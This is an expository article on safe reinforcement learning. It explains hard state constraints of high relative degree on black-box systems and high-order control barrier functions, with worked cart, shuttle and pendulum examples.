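# Learning control policies that guarantee high-relative-degree state constraints on black-box systems

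## Learned controllers, hard constraints and black-box systems

Safe reinforcement learning studies controllers that improve by trial and error but must keep a machine within stated limits. One of its harder problems arises when the limit must hold at every moment, the controller's commands affect the limited quantity only indirectly, and the machine's equations are unknown. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) proposes a method for this problem. *POLICEd RL*, an earlier paper by the same authors (2024), treats the easier case in which the commands act on the limited quantity directly.

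Engineers want proof that a learned controller satisfies its constraints because testing a trained network reveals little about untested situations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists the known weaknesses of learned robot controllers: they are hard to interpret, they perform poorly outside their training conditions, and an adversary can mislead them with crafted inputs. Even with a well-chosen training objective, a controller can score highly and still behave unsafely.

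### The control loop

Take a cart on a straight track with a wall at the 10-metre mark. Two numbers describe it for present purposes, its position p and its velocity v, and together they form the *state*, x = (p, v). A motor accelerates or brakes the cart by at most 2 m/s². That acceleration is the *input*, u. The *dynamics* give the rate of change of the state from the current state and input:

ẋ = f(x, u)

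The dot means "rate of change in time". For the cart, f gives ṗ = v and v̇ = u. Control engineers call the cart, motor and track the *plant*. A *policy* π is a rule that turns the measured state into an input, u = π(x). Together, the plant and policy form the *closed loop*, ẋ = f(x, π(x)). It has no free input, so the cart's starting state determines its whole future.

Suppose the policy is u = 0.16(9 − p) − 0.8v, which pulls the cart toward the 9-metre mark and damps its motion. Released from rest at zero, the cart approaches 9 metres without passing it. With 0.1 in place of 0.8, the cart hits the wall, and without the wall it would reach about 15 metres. Safety is therefore a property of the closed loop, and examining the policy or the plant alone cannot establish it.

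Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function R(x, u) that scores each moment; for the cart, the reward might be higher the closer the cart stops to the wall without hitting it. A learning algorithm runs the current policy, records states, inputs and rewards, and adjusts the policy so that inputs that led to high reward become more likely. The policy is usually a neural network π_θ with weights θ. The algorithm tries to maximise the expected discounted return, which is the summed reward averaged over starting states and any randomness in the plant. In this sum, the reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, a distribution of starting states, and the probabilities of each next state given the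 current state and action.

Much of this procedure's appeal is that it doesn't require a formula for f, but it doesn't rule out crashes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product and may damage itself, the factory or people nearby while it experiments. The cart's reward increases the risk of a crash because the policies that score best stop closest to the wall.

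### An affine constraint and its half-space

The limits at issue here have the form

y = Cx ≤ y_max

where C is a row of fixed weights, so that y is a weighted sum of the state variables. This is an *affine constraint*. For the cart C = (1, 0), which makes y the position, and y_max = 10. Drawn in a plane with p across and v upward, the constraint is a vertical line at p = 10, and the cart may occupy everything to its left. With more state variables the line becomes a flat surface, a hyperplane, which cuts the space of states into a permitted half and a forbidden half. The weights in C fix the tilt. With C = (1, 0.5) the constraint reads p + 0.5v ≤ 10, which limits where the cart would be half a second from now if it held its speed.

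This form of constraint is restrictive because a single half-space cannot describe a round obstacle or limits on both sides of zero. In one experiment, Bouvier and colleagues balance a pole that should stay within 0.2 radians of vertical in either direction, but they guarantee only the upper limit. They leave handling several constraints at once to future work.

Whatever the shape of the region, some states inside it lead to a violation under every policy. A cart 1 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s satisfies p ≤ 10, but braking at 2 m/s², it needs v²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop, so it will crash whatever the policy does. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a vehicle that approaches an obstacle too fast, and conclude that a controller has to keep the state inside a smaller set that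 excludes such states.

### Three strengths of promise

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety, in which the system encourages constraint satisfaction, satisfies the constraint with a stated probability, or always satisfies it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between expected, probabilistic and state-wise safety.

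At the weakest level the designer either subtracts a penalty from the reward or caps the average violation. The standard formal version of the cap is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds to the ordinary process a cost c, for instance 1 for every time step the cart spends past the line and 0 otherwise, together with a limit d. A policy is acceptable if

E[ Σ γ^t c(x_t, u_t) ] ≤ d

where E denotes the average over runs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the popularity of this version down to its algebra. The cost has the same structure as the reward, so an algorithm can add the two with a weight and proceed as usual. It also needs no model of the plant, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names as the main advantage of soft constraints; most of the field's research takes this route.

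A policy can satisfy such a cap and still crash. Suppose the cart's policy acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, giving 500 steps per run, with d = 1 and no discounting. If the cart stops properly in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 80 steps beyond the line in the other, the expected cost is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, which is under the limit. A warehouse that makes 1,000 such runs a day will see about ten crashes a day.

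Discounting can make the expected cost understate violations even more. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has weight 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, so a policy that hits the wall at the end of every 500-step run would have an expected cost below 0.01.

The expected cost itself may also exceed its limit d during training. For Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known algorithm for these problems, Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far above d one update can push the expected cost in the worst case. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

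A small enough limit on the expected number of violating steps can still guarantee a required probability of safety, because the chance of at least one violation in a run cannot exceed that expected number. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the two formulations. Capping the expected undiscounted count at 0.01 therefore keeps the crash probability at or below 1 per cent. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) derive a guarantee for discounted costs too, which loosens by an amount that vanishes as γ approaches 1. A controller can meet the 1 per cent requirement and still exceed the cap. The warehouse cart crashes in exactly 1 per cent of runs, but its expected count is 0.8, eighty times the cap.

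The stricter condition may still be more practical. Mestres and colleagues found that training directly on the crash probability tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse, so they trained on the accumulated cost instead. Their method taught a humanoid robot to squat with fewer episodes that violated constraints than Constrained Policy Optimization. A plain penalty did about as well with the right weight, but that weight varied by task and they knew of no way to choose it beforehand. They also report that their experiments did not meet some of their theorems' assumptions, including the required number of trial runs per update.

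In guarantees of the second kind, the stated probability may apply to each time step, as in Brunke and colleagues, or to the whole run, as in Mestres and colleagues. If a cart is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 500 steps, and the steps are independent, it completes a run without a violation less than 1 per cent of the time. Some guarantees also cover the training period. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep a finite set of candidate models of the plant and require the constraint to hold under all of them. Under regularity conditions, they derive safety with high probability throughout learning, and they have run the method on real robots.

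The third kind, a *hard constraint*, requires y(t) ≤ y_max at every time t in every run. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses the same formulation, maximising return subject to the state being admissible at every step. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard safety suits cases in which one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of a power grid's voltage limit, but it requires accurate models and some tolerance of over-cautious behaviour. A soft constraint is enough for a brief excess of speed that the machine can correct.

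A "hard" constraint here is one that a theorem guarantees will hold under certain assumptions. Bouvier and colleagues assume that the plant is deterministic, so the same state and input always produce the same motion. If a random gust could push the cart with unlimited force, no policy could guarantee the constraint.

### What a black box grants

The need for an accurate model is awkward for reinforcement learning, which people often choose because they have none. The literature compromises by working with a *black-box system*, a term it uses more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Bouvier and colleagues have no formula for f, but they can supply a state and an input and receive the resulting rate of change. Zhao and colleagues' black box returns the next state, one sampling interval later. It can be either a high-fidelity simulator of the machine or a neural network fitted to data from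 the machine. If a proof relies on queries to a fitted network, it applies to the machine only as far as the fit is good.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simple check that only requires evaluating the system. The controller tries a candidate input in the simulator for one step and discards it if the outcome is unsafe. To be useful, the check must account for velocity as well as position. When the cart is at 9.9 metres and moving at 1 m/s, one step of 0.02 seconds takes it to about 9.92 metres under any permitted input. Every input therefore passes a check on position alone, even though the cart needs 0.25 metres to stop and has only 0.1.

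A black-box system does not provide the derivative of f. Many training methods adjust a network by tracing an error back through every operation that produced it, and *SABLAS* (2022) explains that an unknown f breaks the chain between the future state and the policy. A finite set of evaluations also leaves infinitely many states unqueried, and it gives no information about f at those states without a further assumption about how smoothly f varies.

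The system is only partly a black box, because Bouvier and colleagues assume that the designer can measure its full state and knows from elementary physics which quantities are rates of change of which others. These assumptions are reasonable for a cart or a pendulum, but less obviously so for a chemical reactor.

Black-box systems also differ in where f can be evaluated. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) distinguish two kinds of access. In ordinary online learning, each run begins from the starting distribution and the learner sees only the trajectory that follows. With local simulator access, the learner can also return to any state it has already visited and continue from there. They prove that local simulator access makes some problems learnable under much weaker conditions than existing online methods need. According to *Sample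 Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023), most algorithms ignore this advantage and treat a simulator as though it were the real world. A physics simulator usually allows even broader access, because the user can set it to any state.

In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier and colleagues liken their black box to the online setting, where f may be a simulator or the actual robot. Their method seems harder to apply to a robot than this suggests, because it samples f across a region of states next to the limit and evaluates it at every corner of that region. In a simulator, finding the cart's acceleration at 9.5 metres and 1 m/s takes one line of code. On a real track, somebody has to bring the cart to that point at that speed, half a metre from the wall, under a policy that nobody has yet shown to be safe, and then estimate the acceleration from noisy sensors. Bouvier and colleagues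 ran the experiments in both of their 2024 papers in simulation, so their guarantee applies most directly to the simulated plant. How far it extends to a physical plant depends on how closely the simulator matches it.

### The problem to be solved

With these terms in place, the problem is to choose the network weights θ so as to

maximise E ∫₀^∞ γ^t R(x(t), π_θ(x(t))) dt

subject to ẋ(t) = f(x(t), π_θ(x(t))) and y(t) = Cx(t) ≤ y_max for all t ≥ 0.

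The average in the first line is over starting states, which are the only source of randomness. Each trajectory must satisfy the constraint, not just the average. The designer knows C, y_max and the set of permitted inputs, and can evaluate f. The requirement applies to the finished policy. Bouvier and colleagues leave safety during training as an open question, while Zhao and colleagues aim to prevent violations from the first trial onward.

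Taken literally, the problem has no solution if the starting states include a cart at 9 metres moving at 4 m/s, so a guarantee must specify which trajectories it covers. The difficulty arises because braking changes the cart's velocity at once and its position only afterwards. Other plants have more such stages between the input and the constrained quantity. The number of stages is the constraint's relative degree, and the higher it is, the earlier the policy has to act.

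## Relative degree: how indirectly the input acts on the constraint

To find the relative degree of a constraint y ≤ y_max, one differentiates y in time until the input u appears. In the form Bouvier and colleagues use,

r = min { k : ∂y^(k)/∂u ≠ 0 for all states x }

where y^(k) is the k-th time derivative of y. For the cart and its wall, y is the position p, and r depends on what the command does:

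- If the command sets the velocity, then ẏ = u and r = 1.
- If it sets the force, and so the acceleration, then ẏ = v and ÿ = u, so r = 2.
- If it sets the force through an actuator that lags, the actual acceleration a follows the commanded one according to ȧ = (u − a)/τ, where τ is the actuator's time constant. Then ẏ = v, ÿ = a and y⁽³⁾ = (u − a)/τ, so r = 3.

Other machines have a higher relative degree. In *Black-Box Control in Theory and Applications*, Levant (2018) gives the textbook example of a robot joint with a springy transmission. The motor's torque accelerates the motor shaft, the shaft's rotation twists the spring, and the spring accelerates the arm, so r = 4 for the arm's angle. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025) write in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* that safety limits on mechanical systems mostly have r above 1. They therefore use high-order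 control barrier functions (HOCBFs), which extend a standard safety tool to such limits, to keep a small quadrotor away from an obstacle.

The derivatives of y below order r depend only on the state, so a change of input cannot alter them immediately. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, call them *generalized inertia*, by analogy with moving bodies. For the force-driven cart, the generalized inertia is the velocity, or both the velocity and the acceleration if the actuator lags. A controller has to remove whatever part of this inertia carries y toward the limit before y reaches it.

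### Stopping distance and the set worth protecting

After rescaling, the force-driven cart obeys ÿ = u with |u| ≤ 1, and the constraint is y ≤ 1. Under full braking from speed v, the cart stops after time v and travels a distance of v²/2. At y = 0.9 and v = 1, it satisfies the constraint but is 0.1 from the limit and needs 0.5 to stop. Even under full braking, it passes y = 1 after about 0.11 time units at a speed of about 0.89, and stops at y = 1.4. No policy can prevent this violation, because every permitted input gives ÿ ≥ −1, so y(t) is at least 0.9 + t − t²/2, which equals 1.4 at t = 1.

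The states worth protecting are those from which braking is enough:

y + v²/2 ≤ 1 if v ≥ 0, and y ≤ 1 if v < 0.

In the plane of y and v, a parabola bounds the protected set on the side where the cart approaches the limit. The set excludes the states between the parabola and the vertical line y = 1, which obey the limit now but must break it later.

The shape of the protected set depends on the input limits. If the cart's maximum deceleration is a instead of 1, the condition becomes y + v²/(2a) ≤ 1. At y = 0.9, the highest safe speed is 0.45 for a = 1 and 0.89 for a = 4. Drawing the boundary therefore requires knowing the maximum deceleration as well as the constraint and the equations of motion.

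Breeden and Panagou obtain this rule as a special case of a general one. Suppose that at every state satisfying the constraint some permitted input gives y^(r) = −a_max, for a fixed positive a_max. Holding y^(r) at that value makes y follow a polynomial in time:

y + ẏt + … + y^(r−1) t^(r−1)/(r−1)! − a_max t^r/r!

The protected set contains the states for which the peak of this polynomial stays at or below the limit. For r = 3, it can exclude states that look safe. For example, if y = 0.5, ẏ = 0 and ÿ = 1, with |y⁽³⁾| ≤ 1, then y is momentarily stationary and halfway to its limit of 1. It still climbs to 1.17, even with y⁽³⁾ held at −1.

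The rule can be overcautious because a_max must be achievable everywhere in the permitted region, so one place with weak brakes shrinks the protected set everywhere. Breeden and Panagou also offer a version that fixes an evasive manoeuvre in advance, simulates it from the current state and records the highest y reached. This version handles more general plants, but a poor manoeuvre gives a small protected set, and the simulation needs a model.

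Much of the safe-learning literature has avoided the problem. In its literature review, *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier and colleagues) mentions one method that models the plant as fully actuated, so that every constraint has r = 1, and another that starts correcting trajectories farther from the limit. A fixed margin of 0.1 protects the rescaled cart only up to a speed of 0.45. Bouvier and colleagues' later method allows for some unavoidable violations and covers only trajectories that enter a buffer where the permitted approach speed falls to zero at the limit.

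### Finding r without the equations

A designer can often work out r without a formula for f. Levant (2021), in *SISO Sliding Mode Control 2019*, remarks that the calculation is usually easy to do orally, by following the shortest route from the input to the constrained quantity. In the space shuttle that Bouvier and colleagues simulate, the angle of attack changes the lift, and the lift changes the vertical acceleration, so a limit on altitude has r = 2. Because this reasoning needs no aerodynamic coefficients, Bouvier and colleagues consider a known r compatible with a black box.

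When the physics is less clear, an experiment may reveal the relative degree r. *Multi-Robot Transfer Learning* (2017) notes that it shows in the plant's response to a step input. Kode, Levant and colleagues (2021), in *Aerospace Sliding Mode Control Toolbox*, turned this into a procedure that applies a step and differentiates the output repeatedly until some derivative jumps. They tested it on a simulated launch vehicle, with thrust deflection as the input and pitch angle as the output. The procedure detected the jump in the fifth derivative without using the vehicle's equations, which also give r = 5.

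Repeated differentiation amplifies small errors, though. Levant estimated the fourth derivative of a smooth, noise-free signal by divided differences. The error was about 0.01 with samples 10⁻³ seconds apart, but about 600,000 with samples 10⁻⁵ seconds apart, from rounding alone. Kode and colleagues use a differentiator designed to resist noise, but measuring a fifth derivative on hardware is still a difficult way to find the relative degree.

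A simulator that advances in time steps has its own trap. Sampling a continuous physical system generically produces a discrete-time system of relative degree one, as *Model Reference Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) points out. If the original cart holds its acceleration u for a step of length Δ, then

p_next = p + vΔ + uΔ²/2

and the input already affects the next position. With Δ = 0.02 seconds and u = 2 m/s² the effect is only 0.4 millimetres, but a test that asks whether the next position depends on u will answer yes and report r = 1. Repeating the test with half the step exposes the error, since the effect shrinks by a factor of four when r = 2 and by roughly eight when r = 3.

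Exact results exist for linear systems. *Data-Based Analysis of Relative Degree and Zero Dynamics in Linear Systems* (Schaa and Berger, 2026) derives conditions under which every linear discrete-time system that could have produced a given record of inputs and outputs has the same relative degree. It also shows how to reconstruct a continuous-time system from data sampled at three suitable rates. These results assume noise-free data and don't cover nonlinear systems such as a shuttle or a pole on a cart.

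Levant (2012), in *Practical relative degree in black-box control*, instead replaced the definition itself. Roughly, a plant has *practical relative degree* r if holding the input clearly positive makes the r-th derivative of a smoothed output clearly positive after a short delay, and holding it clearly negative makes that derivative clearly negative (the two signs may be swapped). This definition doesn't depend on the plant's equations. In his 2018 lecture, Levant applies it to a simulated car with awkward actuator, sensor and steering dynamics. The car's exact relative degree doesn't exist, and would be 10 if the dynamics were smooth, but its practical relative degree is 3. A controller designed for 3 kept the tracking error within 0.16 metres. Gallardo Hernández, Fridman and colleagues, in *High-order sliding-mode control for blood glucose*, also found a practical relative degree of 3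 for both the simplest and the most complicated model of glucose regulation they examined.

This is good evidence that the practical number is the useful one for tracking, but weaker evidence that it is enough for a hard constraint. Levant says exact tracking is impossible under the practical definition, and his error bound grows with the delay and with the error of the smoothed output. An error of 0.16 metres is acceptable on a road, but beside a wall it requires a safety margin proved large enough to cover it. *SABLAS* accordingly lists practical relative degree among black-box techniques that lack a formal safety guarantee.

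### A wrong r, or an input that loses its effect

Underestimating r makes the protected set too large. Suppose the designer of the rescaled cart assumes r = 2, but the actuator lags with τ = 0.2. By the stopping-distance rule, full braking is just enough at y = 0.5 and v = 1. Starting from zero acceleration, the real cart travels 0.68 before stopping at y = 1.18. If the motor was still pushing forward at full strength when the brake command came, the cart stops at y = 1.40.

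Such mistakes are easy to make because r depends on the model as well as the machine. Levant reports that r is almost always 2, 3 or 4 in models, because engineers want simple models and either move significant parts of the real system into "actuators" and "sensors" or ignore them. *Mathematical Black-Box Control* treats even the presence of an actuator as uncertain. An r that is correct for a simulator may therefore be too low for the robot.

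Overestimating r causes a different problem. If the designer assumes r = 3 for a cart whose command sets the acceleration directly, the supposed generalized inertia includes ÿ. But ÿ equals u, so it isn't a function of the state and can jump whenever the policy changes its output.

Even a correct r may fail at particular states. Levant's simpler car model drives at constant speed and has the rate of steering as its input. Its sideways position y has r = 3, and the coefficient of the input in y⁽³⁾ is proportional to cos φ/cos²θ, where φ is the car's heading and θ is the steering angle. The coefficient is zero at φ = 90°. If y is the distance travelled toward a wall, the car is then heading straight at the wall, and a slight turn immediately changes its motion along the wall but hardly changes its speed of approach.

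The shuttle has a similar problem. In the simulation by Bouvier and colleagues, lift varies with the angle of attack α as sin²α cos α, which has zero slope at α = 0, and drag depends on α only through lift. Small changes in the input around that angle therefore barely affect the vertical acceleration. Strictly, this conflicts with their definition, which requires the input's effect to be nonzero at every state. Their proof can still hold, because it relies on a bound for the closed loop's y^(r) and never divides by the input's effect. In practice, though, it may be harder to train a policy that meets the bound.

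Other authors define r more loosely. Breeden and Panagou require only that the effect be nonzero on some set of states, and Levant defines r locally, around a point. These definitions cover more systems, but the designer must check that the input still affects the constraint where it is needed. For the quadrotor of Pan and colleagues, modelled as a point with commanded acceleration, the effect on squared distance vanishes only at the obstacle's centre, where the vehicle should never be. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) makes the check on a model identified from data. Both outputs have r = 2, and the matrix of input effects has a constant determinant of 0.5, so the inputs always affect the outputs in the fitted model. Whether this holds for the plant depends on whether the identified terms are right.

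### Coordinates that list the inertia first

The state x as sensors report it may not show the generalized inertia directly. Bouvier and colleagues therefore assume an invertible map T to a new state s = T(x), with

s₁ = y, s₂ = ẏ, …, s_r = y^(r−1)

and n − r further components that complete the description, where n is the number of state variables. Limits on speed or acceleration toward the constraint then become limits on single coordinates. There is always room for them when r is well defined, because the gradients of y, ẏ, …, y^(r−1) are linearly independent, as Levant notes, and so r cannot exceed n.

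It is a standard result that T exists, but for a black box the designer must also write T down without using f. This seems impossible in general, because ẏ = Cf(x, u) depends on f. It works only when the required derivatives are already measured or follow from geometry. In the pendulum experiment of Bouvier and colleagues, the sensors measure cart position, pole angle and the two velocities, so T only reorders these measurements to put the angle and its rate first.

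For the shuttle, T maps the measured state of altitude h, flight-path angle γ and speed v to (h, ḣ, γ). The formula ḣ = v sin γ follows from trigonometry and requires no aerodynamics. Recovering the speed requires v = ḣ/sin γ, which is undefined in level flight, where γ = 0 and every speed gives ḣ = 0. The buffer in that experiment covers sinking speeds of at least 6 feet per second, so no physically possible state inside it has γ = 0. But the successful landings end in level flight, where T has no inverse.

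Both experiments have r = 2, so the only derivative T has to supply is a velocity. When r is 3 or more, T must also supply an acceleration, which usually depends on the unknown dynamics. For the springy robot joint, s₃ is the arm's angular acceleration, which depends on the spring's stiffness, the friction and the arm's inertia. A designer who can query f could read that acceleration from the simulator, since it doesn't depend on the input. Computing s₄, the rate of change of that acceleration, would require numerical differentiation, and inverting T would mean solving for the state that produces a given s. Bouvier and colleagues call the existence of a suitable T a mild assumption, which seems fair for r = 2 but optimistic for higher r.

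## Barrier functions for high relative degree when the model is known

The stopping-distance rule works for the cart because its motion under full braking is easy to solve. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, nobody can draw the protected set by hand. A designer who knows the equations can instead use a *control barrier function* (CBF), which turns safety into an inequality that the controller checks at its current state. The theory usually assumes that the input enters the dynamics linearly:

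ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f is only the drift, the plant's motion at zero input, and g is the effect of each unit of input. Many machines, including the cart, have this form. The shuttle of Bouvier and colleagues does not, because its input is an angle that enters the dynamics through sines and cosines.

### The condition for relative degree one

Let h be a function of the state that is nonnegative exactly where the constraint holds, such as h = y_max − y. It is a CBF if every state has a permitted input for which

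ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h)

where ∇h is the gradient of h and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = kh, with a positive gain k. Then h can shrink no faster than an exponential decay, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt), and a trajectory that starts with h ≥ 0 never loses it. For any other α it is enough to look at the boundary, where h = 0 and the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0. The state can slide along the boundary or turn inward, but it can't cross. Control theorists call a set with this property *forward invariant*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the boundary test to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. Their theorem also requires that the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary and that the controller's output does not jump as the state changes.

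The rescaled cart has its limit at y = 1. We first assume that the command sets the cart's velocity, so that ẏ = u. With h = 1 − y and k = 1, the condition is u ≤ 1 − y. The cart can approach the limit at up to 0.1 when y = 0.9 and up to 0.01 when y = 0.99, and it never reaches the limit.

Some earlier barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which would forbid the cart from moving closer to the wall. The term α(h) relaxes this requirement. It also helps the cart recover if a gust pushes it past the limit, because h is then negative, −α(h) is positive, and the inequality requires h to increase. Early CBFs were *reciprocal* functions such as 1/h, which grow without bound at the limit and also have high-order versions. Ames and colleagues generally prefer h itself because it remains well defined outside the safe set.

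A *safety filter* uses the inequality to correct a policy. At each control step it solves

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over permitted u, subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h)

and sends the solution to the plant in place of the policy's proposal π(x). Since x is known at that moment, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly. For the cart the solution is simply the smaller of the proposal and the bound, provided the brakes can deliver it.

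### Why the input disappears

Now let the command set the acceleration again, so that ÿ = u and r = 2. Then ḣ = −v, and the condition reads v ≤ k(1 − y). It restricts the state, but it contains no u. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, show the same thing for a car that must stay at least a distance δ behind another car moving at constant speed v₀. The condition becomes

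v₀ − v + 0·u + (gap − δ) ≥ 0

A filter built on this inequality accepts every acceleration, even full throttle, while the following car is slow enough. Once the car is too fast, the filter rejects them all, even full braking.

A different h can avoid the problem. For the cart moving toward the wall, h = 1 − y − v²/2 gives ḣ = −v(1 + u), which contains the input, and full braking (u = −1) makes ḣ zero. This h is an ordinary CBF. But it is also the stopping-distance rule, so the designer had to know the protected set before writing this h down. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) makes the general point that a CBF is easy to use once one has it, but finding a valid one for a plant with limited inputs is hard.

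### The chain of conditions

A *high-order control barrier function* (HOCBF) starts from the simple h and differentiates until the input appears. Xiao and Belta define

ψ₀ = h
ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + α₁(ψ₀)
…
ψ_r = ψ̇_(r−1) + α_r(ψ_(r−1))

where each α_i is a function of the same kind as α. If the constraint has relative degree r, then u appears first in ψ_r, and the filter enforces ψ_r ≥ 0.

The proof works backward from ψ_r to h. If ψ_r ≥ 0 at all times, then ψ̇_(r−1) ≥ −α_r(ψ_(r−1)), which is the first-order condition with ψ_(r−1) in place of h. So ψ_(r−1) stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. That gives the first-order condition for ψ_(r−2), and the same step repeats until it reaches h. Each step requires its function to start nonnegative, so the argument fails if any of ψ₀, …, ψ_(r−1) is negative initially.

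The cart at y = 0.9 and v = 1 shows what then happens. With both α functions equal to the identity, ψ₀ = 0.1, so the cart satisfies the constraint, but ψ₁ = −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. If the brakes are unlimited and the filter holds ψ₂ at exactly zero from then on, the gap to the wall follows (0.1 − 0.9t)e^(−t). The cart hits the wall after 0.11 time units, even though the filter enforces its inequality throughout, and reaches y = 1.30 before it turns back.

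An HOCBF thus guarantees forward invariance of the set where ψ₀, …, ψ_(r−1) are all nonnegative, and *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) stresses that this is not the whole constraint set. For the cart, the invariant set is the states with y ≤ 1 and v ≤ 1 − y. The extra conditions limit the generalized inertia, as the stopping-distance rule did.

Xiao and Belta point out that a designer can usually choose the α functions to make the starting conditions hold. With α₁(h) = 10h, the state y = 0.9, v = 1 has ψ₁ = 0 and is formally acceptable, but enforcing ψ₂ ≥ 0 from there takes a deceleration of 10, ten times what the rescaled cart can produce. No choice of α₁ helps a cart that is already at the wall and moving into it, because then h = 0 and ψ₁ = −v < 0.

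The chain also has a problem at states where the input loses its effect, because the drift alone must satisfy the inequality there and may not. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) rules such states out of the safe set, whereas *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) allows them as long as the inequality remains solvable there. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the input's coefficient is zero along a line and the inequality fails for every choice of α₁ and α₂.

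### Exponential barrier functions

Nguyen and Sreenath had already worked out the case of linear functions, α_i(ψ) = k_iψ, in 2016. They called the result an *exponential CBF*. For r = 2 the chain collapses to

ḧ + (k₁ + k₂)ḣ + k₁k₂h ≥ 0

and for general r the coefficients come from multiplying out (s + k₁)(s + k₂)…(s + k_r). Choosing the gains amounts to choosing the rates at which h may decay, which control engineers know as pole placement.

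The gains must be real and positive, which is stricter than ordinary stability. For example, a system that satisfies ḧ + ḣ + h ≥ 0 with equality settles at h = 0, but h oscillates on the way because s² + s + 1 has no real roots. A cart that follows this rule from rest at y = 0 overshoots the wall at y = 1 and reaches about y = 1.16. The gains also depend on the plant's initial state. *Provable Probabilistic Safety and Feasibility-Assured Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) lists the requirement that each k_i be at least −ψ̇_(i−1)/ψ_(i−1), evaluated at that state. For the cart's first gain, this bound is v/(1 − y), the speed divided by the remaining gap, so a fast start close to the wall requires a large gain and hard braking.

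### The filter on the cart

With ÿ = u, h = 1 − y and both gains equal to 1, the chain is

ψ₀ = 1 − y
ψ₁ = −ẏ + (1 − y)
ψ₂ = −u − ẏ + ψ₁ = −u − 2ẏ + (1 − y)

so ψ₂ ≥ 0 means

u ≤ −2ẏ + (1 − y)

At y = 0.2 and ẏ = 0.3, the starting conditions hold (ψ₀ = 0.8, ψ₁ = 0.5) and the bound is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.7, the filter reduces it to 0.2, but it leaves an acceleration of −0.4 (braking) unchanged.

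At y = 0.6 and ẏ = 0.4, ψ₁ is exactly zero and the bound is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so the filter brakes at 0.4 or harder, whatever the policy outputs. If it keeps applying exactly the bound, the gap shrinks as 0.4e^(−t) and never closes.

This is safe but quite cautious, since full braking from a speed of 0.4 takes a distance of 0.08 and the cart is 0.4 from the wall. The caution affects performance more near the wall. At y = 0.9, the filter caps the speed at 0.1, whereas the stopping-distance rule allows 0.45.

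### When no permitted input satisfies the inequality

The definition of an HOCBF requires that some *permitted* input satisfies ψ_r ≥ 0 at every state in the invariant set. This is easy to forget to check when writing down a chain. The cart's accelerations lie between −1 and 1. At y = −3 and ẏ = 3, the starting conditions hold (ψ₀ = 4, ψ₁ = 1), but the inequality requires u ≤ −2, so the quadratic program is *infeasible* (it has no solution). Full braking from this state stops the cart at y = 1.5.

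The filter can also let a cart reach such a state from a safe start. Consider a cart that starts at rest at y = −19, twenty units from the limit, with a policy that always proposes full acceleration. The bound starts at 20, far above the motor's maximum, so the filter passes every command for the first 4.48 time units. By then the cart is moving at 4.48 and needs 10.04 units to stop, but only 9.96 remain, so a crash is already unavoidable when the filter first intervenes. About half a time unit later, the inequality requires more than full braking. If the controller brakes as hard as it can from that moment, the cart hits the wall at a speed of about 1.9.

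The theorem doesn't apply here because, with these gains and these brakes, 1 − y is not an HOCBF on the whole set. But a designer can follow the recipe without discovering this, and the filter works well in every test that begins near the wall.

Xiao and Belta propose reducing such conflicts by scaling down the α functions, so that the filter intervenes earlier and more gently. If both gains of the cart are 0.2, the inequality never requires more than full braking as long as the gap is at most 25. But these gains also limit the cart's speed to 0.02 at y = 0.9.

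A nonlinear α₁ does better. With α₁(h) = √(2h), the condition ψ₁ ≥ 0 becomes v ≤ √(2(1 − y)), which is the stopping-distance rule again, and ψ₂ ≥ 0 becomes

u ≤ −v/√(2(1 − y)) + α₂(ψ₁)

Inside the set, the first term is never below −1, so full braking always satisfies the inequality. The theorem requires differentiable functions, but the square root has infinite slope at zero. Replacing it with √(2(h + c)) − √(2c), for a small positive c, fixes this and makes the condition slightly more conservative. The square root works because the 2 under it is twice the cart's maximum deceleration. For plants whose braking power varies with the state, finding a suitable α₁ is about as hard as finding the protected set.

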